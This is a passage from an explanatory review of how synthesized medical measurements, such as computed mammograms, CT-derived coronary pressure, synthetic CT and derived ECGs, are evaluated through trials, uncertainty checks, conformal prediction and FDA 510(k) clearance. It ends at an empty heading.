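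The readers should not know whether an image is real or what the patient's diagnosis was, and they should see a patient's real and synthetic images weeks apart. In Joshi and colleagues' breast MRI study, the radiologists saw the two side by side. It is also better to judge both images against an independent standard, such as a biopsy or later follow-up. If the real test is the standard, every disagreement counts against the synthesizer, even when the synthesizer was right.

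Before the study starts, researchers should fix a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of accuracy they would accept. Suppose 400 patients have cancer. The real test detects the cancer in 360 of them and the synthesized test in 348. The real test detects 28 cases that the synthesized test misses, and misses 16 that the synthesized test detects.

1. The loss in sensitivity is (28 − 16) / 400 = 3 percentage points.
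2. Its standard error is √(28 + 16 − (28 − 16)² / 400) / 400 = 1.65 percentage points.
3. The upper end of the 95% interval is 3 + 1.96 × 1.65 = 6.2 percentage points.

The study shows that the synthesized test is good enough if the margin is 10 points, but fails to show it if the margin is 5. Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the data can therefore reach whichever conclusion they prefer.

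Results by subgroup are necessary because a good average can hide a group for which the synthesizer works badly. If it is right for 97% of patients who have not had surgery but only 60% of the 5% who have, its overall accuracy is still 95%. A study of 300 consecutive patients would include about 15 who have had surgery. If the synthesizer is right for nine of them, its true accuracy in that group could be from about 32% to 84%.

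Researchers have to count every patient, including those for whom the software gave no usable output. They should also test one fixed version of the synthesizer, since an update partway through would mix the error rates of two versions.

### The rule of three

Researchers sometimes report that a synthesizer made no serious error at all. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the one that makes the probability 5%:

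(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. With no failures in 300 cases, the upper limit is 3/300, or about 1%. A synthesizer that fails seriously in one case in 100 has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 without a serious failure. If hospitals used it for 50,000 patients a year, 500 of them could be affected.

Researchers need about 3,000 cases without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000. Most of the studies described so far are much smaller. In the multi-center prostate study, all 25 patients in the main phase completed MRI-only treatment, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 11%.

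The cases also have to be independent and representative. Three hundred slices from ten patients are not 300 independent cases. If failures occur mainly in people with hip implants, who make up 2% of patients, 300 cases include about six such people, and six successes are compatible with a failure rate of 39% in that group. The rule also holds only if someone would have noticed a failure, which is doubtful if the only check was whether the image looked right.

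### Mammograms computed from 3D scans

Two computed measurements have reached large randomized trials. The first is a 2D mammogram computed from a 3D breast scan. In the 3D scan, called tomosynthesis, a machine takes several low-dose X-ray images from different angles, and software turns them into thin slices in which overlapping tissue is less likely to hide a tumor. Radiologists also want an ordinary 2D image for an overview and for comparison with earlier mammograms, but taking one separately increases the radiation dose considerably. *A randomized controlled trial of digital breast tomosynthesis versus digital mammography* describes how to avoid the extra dose by computing the 2D image from the 3D scan's X-ray data.

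The most direct test replaces a real 2D image with a computed one while radiologists keep the 3D slices. *Systematic and quality-assured early diagnosis of sporadic breast cancer* reports that prospective studies of this kind found the computed image non-inferior.

Later trials compared the whole new procedure with standard screening. The largest with published results is TOSYMA, in Germany. *Radiation exposure and screening yield by digital breast tomosynthesis compared to mammography* reports that the trial randomly assigned 99,689 women at 17 screening units to either a 3D scan with a computed 2D image or standard 2D mammography. The ASCO Post's *Breast Cancer Screening With Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Plus Synthesized Mammography* lists the trial's two main measures as the number of invasive cancers found at screening and the number of invasive interval cancers, which doctors diagnose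 within two years of a normal result.

| Result | 3D scan with computed 2D | Standard 2D |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancers found at screening, per 10,000 women | 71 | 48 |
| Invasive interval cancers within 12 months, per 10,000 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| Invasive interval cancers within 24 months, per 10,000 | 14.2 | 18.6 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 83.5% | 72.3% |

The first result, from 2022, was clear, but the result for interval cancers, reported in October 2026, was not. Their rate over two years was 24% lower with the 3D procedure, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to CURE's *3D vs. Standard Mammograms* (2026). The rates correspond to about 71 and 92 women, and the difference of 21 has a standard error of about 13. Universität Münster's *Tomosynthese im Screening entdeckt häufiger Brustkrebs* implies that the difference in the first year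 was significant, but a difference between counts of about 22 and 31 would not normally be. The trial recruited about 20,000 fewer women than planned, possibly because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

The main dispute is about what the extra detected cancers mean. Screening found 23 more per 10,000 women, but only about 4 fewer appeared in the following two years. The next screening might have found some of the rest anyway, and earlier treatment could help those women. Others might never have caused symptoms, and treating those would have been unnecessary. A Norwegian cohort study cited in *Systematic and quality-assured early diagnosis of sporadic breast cancer* found a 50% higher detection rate but no change in interval cancers. The TOSYMA team plans to study the next screening round, which should show how many of the extra cancers were found early.

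In the randomized To-Be trial in Bergen, Norway, Hofvind and colleagues (2019) found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 women with the 3D procedure and 6.1 with standard mammography, a difference that chance could easily explain. Two other studies found fewer interval cancers than in their comparison groups. *Interval cancer in the Córdoba Breast Tomosynthesis Screening Trial (CBTST)* reports 0.93 per 1,000 against 1.8, and the study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Swedish study underlines potential value of digital breast tomosynthesis* (2021) found 1.6 against 2.8. However, the Córdoba trial was not randomized, and it used a real 2D image alongside the 3D scan.

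Higher detection does not seem to come with more false alarms. Hall (2025), in *Study Shows Higher Recall PPV and Lower False-Positive Recall Rate*, reports that TOSYMA's 3D group had fewer. However, reading took twice as long, at 109 seconds per examination compared with 54, according to AuntMinnie's *DBT plus synthesized mammo has higher cancer detection rate*.

No trial has yet shown that this kind of screening reduces deaths. *Accuracy and Effectiveness of Mammography versus Mammography and Tomosynthesis* describes the plan for TMIST, a US trial that will compare the number of advanced cancers over 4.5 years, a measure closer to survival. TOSYMA cannot show how much of the benefit came from the computed image, because the radiologists who used it also had the real 3D slices, which probably account for most of the benefit.

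### Coronary pressure computed from CT

The second case is a closer parallel to a synthesized measurement, because the computed result can replace an invasive test. When a coronary artery is narrowed, doctors want to know whether the narrowing limits blood flow enough to justify a stent or bypass surgery. They can thread a wire with a pressure sensor into the artery, give a drug that increases flow, and calculate the fractional flow reserve:

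FFR = pressure beyond the narrowing / pressure in the aorta

A result of 0.80 or less usually means the narrowing is important. CT-FFR estimates this ratio without a wire. Software builds a 3D model of the arteries from a contrast CT scan, uses the heart muscle's mass to estimate how much blood it needs, and assumes that the smallest vessels respond to the drug as they do in a typical person. It then solves the equations of fluid flow to find the pressure at each point.

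The shape of the arteries comes from the patient, but the response of the small vessels comes from other people, like the 5 in the Friedewald formula. Suppose the aortic pressure is 100 and the software calculates a drop of 25 across the narrowing, for an FFR of 0.75. If the patient's small vessels are diseased and the true flow is 30% lower, the true drop is 17.5 if pressure loss is proportional to flow, or about 12 if it is proportional to the square of flow. The true FFR is therefore between about 0.83 and 0.88, and the patient would not need a stent on this criterion.

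Researchers first tested CT-FFR against the pressure wire in the same patients. In DeFACTO, Min and colleagues (2012) studied 252 patients at 17 centers. Their preset goal was for the lower end of the confidence interval for accuracy to exceed 70%. Accuracy was 73% (interval 67% to 78%), so the trial missed its goal, though CT alone was less accurate, at 64%. In the NXT trial, Nørgaard and colleagues (2014) tested newer software on 254 patients. Accuracy was 81%, compared with 53% for CT alone, mainly because CT-FFR correctly ruled out a significant narrowing in many more patients.

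Near the threshold, CT-FFR is less accurate than these averages. Cook and colleagues (2017) combined five studies with 908 vessels and found that CT-FFR and the wire led to the same classification in 82% of them. When the computed value was above 0.90, they agreed 98% of the time. When it was between 0.70 and 0.80, they agreed only 46% of the time, so more than half of these positive results were negative by the wire. Doctors need the test most in borderline cases, and a study with many clearly healthy or clearly blocked arteries will overestimate how well it works in them.

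Rejected scans are another problem. Driessen and colleagues (2019) compared several heart tests in 208 patients, and the CT-FFR software could analyze only 83% of the vessels. CT-FFR was the most accurate test for those vessels, but PET did better when the researchers included the vessels the software could not analyze.

Later studies measured what happened to patients. In PLATFORM, Douglas and colleagues (2015) compared two successive groups totaling 584 patients. Among patients whose doctors had planned an invasive angiogram (an X-ray examination through a tube in the artery), 73% of those given usual care had an angiogram that showed no significant narrowing, compared with 12% of those given CT and CT-FFR. However, patients were not randomly assigned to the groups.

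Randomized trials gave more modest results. In the British FORECAST trial, Curzen and colleagues (2021) assigned 1,400 patients either to usual care or to CT, with CT-FFR where needed. The CT group had about a fifth fewer invasive angiograms, but the groups did not differ significantly in costs, the main measure, or in rates of serious heart problems.

The apparent benefit in PRECISE was much larger, but almost all of it came from fewer unnecessary angiograms. Douglas and colleagues (2023) assigned 2,103 patients to usual testing or to a strategy that postponed tests for those at lowest risk and gave the others CT, with CT-FFR if needed. The main outcome was death, heart attack or an invasive angiogram that found no significant narrowing, and it occurred in 4.2% of patients with the new strategy and 11.3% with usual testing. A strategy that sends fewer patients for angiography will reduce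 the number of unnecessary angiograms almost automatically. For death or heart attack alone, the estimated risk was 1.5 times as high with the new strategy, with an interval from 0.7 to 3.2. The trial was too small to show whether the strategy was safer or more dangerous, and it cannot separate the effect of CT-FFR from that of CT or of postponing tests.

It is also unclear how much the real test improves outcomes. In the ISCHEMIA trial of 5,179 patients with stable coronary disease, Maron and colleagues (2020) found that routinely offering invasive treatment did not reduce the overall rate of death and major heart problems. The trial did not select patients by FFR, but its results suggest that a computed test could match the wire measurement perfectly and still have little effect on survival. The computed test's main benefit may be to spare people an invasive procedure.

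### How far this evidence applies to learned generators

These trials show that a computed result can become part of routine care without a measurable loss to patients. They are weaker evidence about a generator trained on data from past patients. A computed mammogram rearranges X-ray data from the same breast, so little has to be inferred, and the radiologist can check any suspicious spot on the slices. CT-FFR requires more inference, but the flow equations hold for arteries of any shape, and engineers can trace a wrong result to a badly drawn artery or an assumption about the small vessels. A network that computes a contrast scan from an unenhanced one has no such equation to constrain its output when the anatomy is unlike that in its training data.

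One randomized trial, TARGET, has tested CT-FFR software that uses machine learning. Yang and colleagues (2023) assigned 1,216 patients at six Chinese hospitals to care guided by this software or to standard care. Among patients who went on to invasive angiography, 28.3% of the software group and 46.2% of the standard-care group had no significant narrowing or had one that doctors did not treat. Major heart problems over the following year were about equally common in both groups.

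TARGET shows that a learned component can pass a demanding test, but the task was unusually favorable. Developers can train a network to imitate a flow calculation on as many simulated arteries as they like, including rare shapes, because they can calculate the right answer for each one. Nobody can calculate the right answer for an amyloid scan or a tumor's contrast uptake, so the training data for networks that synthesize these is limited to real patients who had both tests.

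Trials are also slow. TOSYMA began recruiting in 2018 and reported its two-year results in 2026, by which time a developer could have replaced a learned synthesizer several times. Each new version may fail on different patients, and the old trial cannot show which. A practical substitute is to keep the paired scans from a sound study hidden from the developers and run every new version on them before hospitals install it. This tests decision agreement within days, although the stored scans will become less typical as hospitals' machines and patients change.

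## Checking a single output and deciding when to do the real test

A paired study might show that a synthesizer leads to the wrong decision for 2% of patients. A doctor looking at one output needs to know whether her patient is one of them, which she can't learn from the overall rate.

Average error can improve while the error in the region that matters gets worse. In *Lesion-Gated Hybrid Synthesis for Virtual Contrast-Enhanced Breast MRI* (2026), scaling a synthetic contrast image by 0.90 everywhere lowered its mean squared error but increased the under-enhancement of tumors by 22.8%. Healthy tissue fills most of a breast image, so it probably dominated the average.

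A check on a single output is useful if the outputs it flags are wrong much more often than the outputs it passes.

### Repeating the synthesis

One check is to run the synthesizer many times with different random noise and mark the places where the results differ. Another is to compare several separately trained models, known as an ensemble. A third, called dropout, randomly switches off parts of one network on each run.

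Ou, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) compared six methods of this general kind in *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis*. Their model computes a contrast CT of the aorta from a CT without contrast and outlines the channel that carries the blood. They counted an error where this outline differed from the real one, so the test measured mistakes in anatomy rather than in pixel brightness.

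The methods were good at finding bad failures. When the overlap between the two outlines was below 0.65, four of the six methods gave the failed image a higher uncertainty than a successful one more than 90% of the time. They were much worse at separating good images from slightly flawed ones. With the best method, the 5% of images with the lowest uncertainty had an average overlap of about 0.93, compared with 0.90 for the basic model on all images.

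At single points in the image, dropout ranked an error above a correct point 83% of the time, repeated sampling 81% and an ensemble of four models 69%. These methods needed 400 runs, which took about 45 seconds per test case. A method that needed only one run scored 49%, no better than guessing.

Repeating the synthesis cannot reveal an error that every run shares. If no training patient had a certain disease, every run may show healthy tissue in a patient who has it. The breast MRI synthesizer that Joshi and colleagues built has a related weakness because it starts from the patient's unenhanced image, and the random noise changes only the strength of the contrast and the fine texture. An older diffusion model that started from pure noise drew the tumor with a different extent on each run. The newer model's consistency makes its images more usable, but if it puts a tumor in the wrong place,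 it will probably do so on every run, and the uncertainty map will show little uncertainty about the location.

### Detecting unusual inputs

A hospital can also check the source measurement before synthesis. *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies* (2026) describes a detector for MRI scans used in radiotherapy. With its threshold set to flag 5% of normal scans, the detector caught about 91% of the abnormal ones, including scans with hip implants.

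As with the ECG alarms for high potassium, most of these alarms would be false if abnormal scans were rare. If 20 of 1,000 scans were abnormal, about 27% of the alarms would be true. That many false alarms is acceptable if a physicist only has to look at the scan for a minute, but not if every alarm leads to an extra CT.

The choice of detector matters a great deal. Ou and colleagues tested whether their methods could recognize slices containing stents (metal tubes that hold an artery open), which none of the training patients had. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, five of the six methods scored between 0.75 and 0.85, while a standard detector that measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images scored 0.43 to 0.44. These figures are rough because the stent slices came from only 18 patients.

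*Scalable, trustworthy generative model for virtual multi-staining from H&E whole slide images* describes reusing the discriminators from training to check whether a new slide resembles the training slides.

No detector of this kind can help when the source looks ordinary but the target is unusual. For example, a person with a lot of amyloid but no brain shrinkage has an unremarkable MRI scan, so the detector will pass it.

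### Consistency with the source and with anatomy

For some measurements, software can calculate what the source would have looked like if the output were correct, and compare this with the real source. *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* (2026) looked for hallucinations by checking how well images fit a CT scanner's readings. It found the most hallucinations in images from a diffusion model that had used those readings least during generation.

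As noted earlier, though, an output can fit its source and still contain hallucinations, so this check catches only those that contradict the data.

*Optical digital twins for disease prevention, diagnosis, therapy, and intervention* calls for consistency checks between a virtual stain and the raw optical data. Huang and colleagues built AQuA, software that assesses a virtual stain without needing a chemical stain for comparison. On kidney tissue, it separated good images from bad ones better than metrics that measure similarity to the chemical stain. But many of the bad images came from deliberately undertrained models, so AQuA may do less well at catching a rare error by a good model.

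Rules of physics and anatomy provide another check. In a synthesized ECG, lead III must equal lead II minus lead I at every instant. A synthetic CT should not contain soft tissue as dense as bone or an unexplained hole in the skull. Checking such rules takes little effort and catches gross faults, but it misses plausible errors. A skull that is 5 mm too thick on one side can still be within the normal range, and a normal ECG computed for a patient who is having a heart attack breaks none of these rules.

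### Conformal prediction

The checks so far produce a warning or a score, but the score has no fixed meaning. Conformal prediction turns the errors on past patients into a margin with a stated probability of containing the true value. Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2025), in *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems*, set out the common version, which works as follows for a 90% interval:

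1. Collect n patients who had both the source and the target measurement and whose data the developers did not use for training.
2. Run the synthesizer on each and record the size of its error, |real value − synthesized value|.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 patients, this is the 90th. Call it q.
4. For a new patient, report the synthesized value ± q.

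The guarantee is:

probability that the true value lies within ± q of the synthesized value ≥ 90%

If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, her error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than q. The argument works for any synthesizer, but a bad one will have a large q.

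This version gives every patient the same margin. A more flexible version starts with the range of repeated samples for each patient, then widens or narrows all the ranges by an amount calculated from the paired patients. Ambiguous cases then get wider intervals. Wen and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds even if the sampler is poor.

The interval can also describe the quantity a doctor will act on. *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction* (2024) computes an interval for the output of a program that looks for disease in the image. A range for the probability of disease is easier to use than a separate range for each of 100,000 points in the image.

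### What 90% coverage can hide

The 90% is an average over all patients. Suppose a synthesizer predicts the CT value of some region, and its errors are normally distributed around zero. Their standard deviation is 5 HU in the 95% of patients without metal implants and 20 HU in the 5% with them. A margin of 9 HU gives 90% coverage overall:

| Patients | Share of all patients | Coverage with a margin of 9 HU | Margin needed for 90% |
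|---|---|---|---|
| Without implants | 95% | 93% | 8 HU |
| With implants | 5% | 35% | 33 HU |
| All | 100% | 90% | – |

The interval is wrong for about two-thirds of the patients with implants, although the guarantee holds exactly as stated.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports on a standard method that gave each image a set of possible labels and met its overall target. Just 10 of 17,778 test images received more than one label, and only 6 of those 10 sets contained the right one. Ten images is a very small sample, but they were the ones the method had marked as uncertain.

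One remedy is to calculate a separate margin for each group, as *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) describes. Each group needs at least nine paired patients for a 90% margin, so a hospital where 5% of patients have implants would need about 180 paired patients to expect nine with implants. Staff must also know which group a new patient belongs to. They can record an implant, but they cannot record that a patient has amyloid without shrinkage, because the scan is supposed to show that.

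Small calibration sets cause another problem. The guarantee averages over all the sets a hospital might have collected, so coverage with any single set can be lower than guaranteed. One time in 20, true coverage will be below about 77% with 19 patients and below about 88% with 999. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory* (2025) notes that large calibration sets are often infeasible in medicine.

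The guarantee also no longer holds when new patients differ from the calibration patients, for example after a scanner upgrade. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) discusses this and adds that the method is less useful when there are only two possible answers. A doctor who gets a set containing both "benign" and "malignant" learns only that the prediction is uncertain.

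### Margins for a synthetic CT

Vallmanya Poch, Estievenart and colleagues applied conformal prediction to translating cone-beam CT into standard CT (*Segmentation-Guided CT Synthesis with Pixel-Wise Conformal Uncertainty Bounds*, 2025). They calculated an interval for every point, with a target coverage of 90%. Because slices from one patient resemble each other, they also widened the intervals to reflect the number of patients rather than the number of slices.

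Coverage in practice can fall far short of the theory. For brain scans, a diffusion model that used only the cone-beam scan had 57% coverage before the adjustment and 60% after. When the model also received outlines of the body and bones, coverage rose to 89%. But the public datasets contained no earlier planning CT, so the outlines came from the same real CT that the model was meant to predict, which probably inflated this result.

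For pancreatic cancer, an ordinary network with the outlines and ten calibration patients reached 99% coverage, but its intervals averaged 42% of the full scale of CT values. If that scale runs from air to dense bone, this is about 850 HU, which is too wide to distinguish lung from muscle.

Vallmanya Poch and colleagues show examples in which the diffusion model's uncertainty maps highlight artifacts and hallucinated regions. They measured coverage and interval width, but not how many missed or invented findings the maps would expose. *QUTCC* (2025), which reconstructs MRI scans from incomplete data, also shows an invented feature inside a region of high uncertainty, but one example is not enough to tell how often this happens.

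Methods for outlining lesions control such errors more directly. *Conformal Lesion Segmentation for 3D Medical Images* (2025) uses calibration patients to choose a threshold that limits the share of a lesion the outline misses. *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (Mossina and Friedrich, 2025) shrinks an outline until the share of falsely marked area is below a chosen limit with high probability. A hospital could adapt either method to synthesized scans if it had reliable outlines from its calibration patients' real scans.

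### What readers did with uncertainty maps

In the breast contrast study, the four radiologists also saw an uncertainty map for each synthetic image. The map was made from ten runs with different noise and was black where the runs agreed and yellow where they differed. With the image and the map, the radiologists would have avoided or postponed the real injection in 64% of assessments.

The map raised their confidence in 32% of assessments and lowered it in 17%. When it lowered their confidence, they asked for real contrast 88% of the time. In complex cases, it lowered confidence in 41% of assessments and raised it in 14%, while in simple cases it lowered confidence in 11% and raised it in 39%. This pattern is desirable if synthesis is less reliable in complex cases.

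These figures show that the map changed decisions, but not that it improved them. A map that lowered confidence in good images would also lead to more injections. The radiologists barely agreed about the map's effect (kappa between 0.02 and 0.10), and they reported cases where it showed high confidence in clinically wrong images. To test for a benefit, researchers would have to compare decisions made with and without the map, and count how many wrong decisions it prevented and how many unnecessary injections it caused.

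### When to do the real test

A doctor should order the real test when the harm she expects it to prevent is greater than the burden of doing it:

expected harm of the best decision without the test − expected harm of the decision with the test > cost + risk + delay of the test

All the terms have to be in the same unit. For the patient whose synthetic amyloid scan gave an SUVR of 1.35, above the treatment threshold of 1.29, the unit can be the burden of a real PET scan. Suppose that treating someone without significant amyloid does 10 units of harm and leaving someone with amyloid untreated does 8.

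1. With normally distributed errors, the chance that this patient is truly above the threshold is 63%.
2. Treating her has an expected harm of 0.37 × 10 = 3.7. Not treating her has an expected harm of 0.63 × 8 = 5.0.
3. The best decision without a PET scan is therefore to treat, at an expected harm of 3.7.
4. If the PET scan is always right, it removes this harm at a burden of 1, so the doctor should order it.

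For a patient with a synthetic SUVR of 1.70, the chance of being below the threshold is 1.3%. The expected harm of treatment is 0.13, so the scan is not worth its burden. Under these assumptions, the doctor should order a PET scan for synthetic values between about 1.08 and 1.53 and act on the synthetic result outside that range. A less accurate PET scan would narrow the range.

Some developers present synthesized measurements as a way to select patients for the real test. *A Dual Path Framework with Hotspot Guided Fusion* (2026) computes PET scans of head and neck cancer from CT and proposes using them only to flag patients who need a real PET scan. In one patient the synthetic hotspot was in the right place but too faint, and in another it was slightly out of place. These errors don't matter much if a real scan follows, but a missing hotspot is dangerous because the patient may never get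 the real scan.

The decision can also be made in stages. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) suggests that a scanner could collect extra data only when the image is too uncertain. Wen and colleagues describe such a procedure, which continues the scan until the conformal interval is narrow enough. They found that a separate 90% guarantee for each stage does not guarantee 90% for the stage where the scan stops, so they calibrate all the stages together.

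The decision rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that among patients given a 1.3% chance of being below the threshold, about 1.3% must be below it. If the true figure is 20% for some group, treating one of them without a PET scan has an expected harm of 2 units, and a doctor who follows the rule will wrongly skip the scan. A conformal interval alone does not supply this probability, because its coverage holds on average across patients and it does not give the chance that a particular patient is on the wrong side of a threshold.

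A hospital that follows the rule will give the real test only to patients with doubtful outputs. As with the patients who never had a potassium test, the hospital also needs to test a random sample of patients with confident outputs to learn how often those outputs are wrong.

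## What regulators require

Before a doctor can decide when to trust a synthesizer, a regulator has to let its manufacturer sell it. In the United States that regulator is the FDA, and the products described here reached the market through a route called 510(k), named after a section of the law on medical devices. The manufacturer does not have to prove from scratch that its product works. It has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. This takes two steps:

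1. The two devices must have the same intended use.
2. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness, and test data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one.

A new kind of device with no suitable predicate needs a different route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer has to supply direct evidence that they are safe and effective.

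### Equivalent to what?

Synthetic CT software imitates the output of a CT scanner, but the FDA usually compares it with other software already on the market, called the predicate. The consultancy Innolitics keeps copies of FDA documents, including two that show this. Innolitics' *MRCAT* covers a synthetic CT product for prostate radiotherapy, cleared in 2016, whose predicate was a program for planning radiation treatment. Innolitics' *BoneMRI* covers software that computes CT-like images of bone from MRI. The FDA cleared it in 2021 as equivalent to SubtleMR, which removes noise from MRI scans and sharpens them.

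SubtleMR and BoneMRI both take in an MRI scan and return what the documents call an enhanced MRI image. SubtleMR filters out noise to produce a cleaner version of the same measurement, but BoneMRI assigns each point a value in Hounsfield units, which an MRI scanner does not measure. BoneMRI's manufacturer acknowledged that the outputs differed but argued that this did not affect safety when doctors used the software as labeled.

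In the second step, real measurements serve as the reference for accuracy. BoneMRI's manufacturer, for example, compared the product's images with real CT scans of the same 61 patients. The wording of the intended use determines which errors the manufacturer has to look for. A product for "visualizing bone" needs evidence about the shape and density of bone, but not about how many fractures a doctor would miss.

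The public summaries of these tests are more detailed than press releases, but they are not independent, because the manufacturer writes them and the FDA publishes them.

### HeartBeam's refusal and clearance

The patient holds HeartBeam's recorder against the chest for 30 seconds while it records the heart's signals in three directions. Software then computes a 12-lead ECG from these signals. The predicate, meaning the earlier device that HeartBeam's was compared with, is a recorder from the late 1990s (FDA, 2025). It also derives 12 leads from three, but it multiplies them by fixed weights. HeartBeam fits the weights to each patient, who therefore needs one standard 12-lead ECG before using the device.

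HeartBeam applied in January 2025 for clearance to assess several heart rhythms, including atrial flutter. In November the FDA found the software not substantially equivalent. HeartBeam's statement on the refusal did not describe the agency's concerns, but the company believed labeling changes could resolve them. It appealed, and the FDA cleared the software on December 8. The reversal took just over two weeks, according to Fierce Biotech's *HeartBeam swells on turning FDA rejection into ECG clearance*.

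The final label allows doctors to use the synthesized ECG only to recognize a normal rhythm and six arrhythmias that are not life-threatening, such as atrial fibrillation and extra beats. It rules out everything else, including heart attacks, ischemia, thickened heart muscle and conduction disorders, and states that the output does not replace a standard 12-lead ECG. Atrial flutter is not on the cleared list, possibly because doctors recognize it partly from the shape of small waves in particular leads, which depends more on accurate synthesis than the timing of beats does.

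The main study in the FDA summary had 127 patients and met all its endpoints, but the summary gives no figures for agreement. *HeartBeam submits 510(k) application to FDA for ECG software* (Gullapalli, 2025) reports that the trial involved 198 people at five centers, and Fierce Biotech gives an agreement of 93.4% across nearly 200 patients. The summary does not explain the difference in patient numbers, so the 93.4% may not describe the 127 patients whose data supported the clearance. A second study, of 45 patients, tested whether the output stayed reliable when the recorder was slightly out of place. Even if it did for all 45, the true failure rate could still be about 6%.

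The limits fit what researchers have found about ECG reconstruction, which preserves signs of rhythm problems much better than signs of a heart attack. They also leave the software with little to add, because the FDA had already cleared the three recorded leads for assessing arrhythmias in December 2024, and a rhythm is usually visible in any lead. The synthesis mainly provides the layout that cardiologists are used to and associate with diagnosing heart attacks. A patient with chest pain may well send a recording from home, and a doctor who sees 12 normal-looking traces could be reassured about a heart attack, the condition that the label excludes. American doctors may legally use a cleared device for purposes outside its label, so the limit restricts HeartBeam's marketing more than it restricts the doctors who read the recordings.

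After the clearance, HeartBeam announced that it would also seek permission to detect heart attacks. That would require a different kind of study, because testing patients with arrhythmias doesn't measure how many heart attacks the synthesized leads would miss.

### Synthetic CT for dose and for bone

MRI Planner, a synthetic CT product for radiotherapy that the FDA cleared in 2022, had to meet limits on error in the dose calculations it is used for. Innolitics' *MRI Planner* describes tests on 58 patients with pelvic cancer and 75 with cancer of the brain, head or neck, in which the manufacturer calculated the dose on both the synthetic and the real CT. In at least 99% of patients, the two results had to agree to within 1 Gy or 5% of the dose throughout the surrounding tissue.

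No patient exceeded that limit. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.2%, so 133 patients were too few to confirm the 99% target with much confidence. Gamma pass rates in the high-dose region averaged at least 99.8%. But the tolerances for the pelvis, head and neck were 3% and 3 mm, looser than those in the MESCAL comparison, where some plans made with licensed products failed.

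The clearance covers photon treatment of adults but not proton treatment, where small density errors matter much more. Within that use, the synthetic CT can replace the real one. AccessGUDID's *MRI Planner*, an entry in the US device registry, describes it as a replacement for the conventional CT in treatment planning.

BoneMRI has a broader use but a label that stops short of replacement. Over three clearances, the use widened and the warning became weaker:

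| Clearance | Body region | Statement about CT | Allowed average error, all tissue | Allowed average error, bone | Test patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Pelvis | Does not replace CT | 10 HU | 55 HU | 61 |
| 2022 | Lower spine added | Does not replace CT | 25 HU | 55 HU | 73 |
| 2024 | Whole spine, and patients from age 12 | Does not replace CT "in general", but can show bone shape and density | 25 HU | 55 HU | 193 |

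The details come from the 2021 documents, those the FDA published in 2022, and the 2024 record in Innolitics' *BoneMRI*. The limit for bone, which matters most here, never changed, and the number of test patients grew. But the 2022 version had the 2021 version as its predicate, and the 2024 version had a later BoneMRI. At each small step, the manufacturer compared its product with its own earlier software, so nobody had to ask whether the latest version was still equivalent to a noise filter.

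All three versions also had to place the bone's surface with an average error below 1 mm. An average can hide a serious local mistake. If 90% of a vertebra's surface is off by 0.5 mm and the other 10% by 5 mm, the average is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.95 mm, and the image passes. A missing hairline fracture would hardly affect the average.

In August 2026 the FDA published documents for a new version that also synthesizes T1 images from another type of MRI scan. To test this feature, the manufacturer had three radiologists assess 59 cases from both the synthetic and the conventional images, at least a month apart. The differences in diagnosis ranged from −1.1 to +0.6 percentage points across broad categories of disease, well within the study's non-inferiority margin of 10 points. With only 59 cases across several categories, the study could still have included almost no examples of a rare condition.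 Oddly, the manufacturer reported diagnostic decisions for the synthetic T1 images, whereas the evidence for the synthetic CT images consists of average errors.

### NextMR and MICSI-PET

The FDA cleared NextMR, a competitor to BoneMRI, in October 2026. NextMR computes three-dimensional images of the bones of the lower spine and sacrum in under a minute, according to Imaging Technology News' *MRI2CT Receives FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Imaging Platform* (2026). The article relies on statements from the company and a surgeon, not on test results, so BoneMRI's documents are the best guide to the kind of evidence involved in clearance.

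BoneMRI needs a dedicated MRI sequence, while NextMR uses the routine scans a patient already has. Using routine scans is more convenient and could spare many people a CT scan, but they may contain less information about bone, and they vary more between hospitals. The company says it aims to use the images from diagnosis through to surgery. A surgeon placing a screw next to a nerve needs to know the largest local error, which an average over the whole spine does not show.

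MICSI-PET, cleared a month earlier, requires a PET scan of the patient. *MR-guided PET Enhancement Software Gets FDA Clearance* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes how the software uses an MRI scan to reduce noise in the PET image and sharpen it, and calculates how much amyloid or tau (another protein involved in Alzheimer's disease) is present. Because the patient has received the tracer, the risk is smaller than with a PET scan synthesized from MRI alone. A neuroradiologist who advises on imaging technology told the outlet that the improvement can be dramatic in borderline cases. But in those cases, a small error in the sharpening could also change the diagnosis.

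The term "CT-like" does not specify what kind of measurement an image was made from. *FDA clears CT-free 3D imaging software for spine, orthopedic surgery* (Eydis, 2026) describes another product cleared in 2026, which builds three-dimensional images during an operation from ordinary X-rays. Unlike MRI scans, these X-rays measure how the patient's tissue weakens an X-ray beam. How much the software has to fill in depends on the number and angles of the X-rays the surgeon takes.

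### Guidance on models

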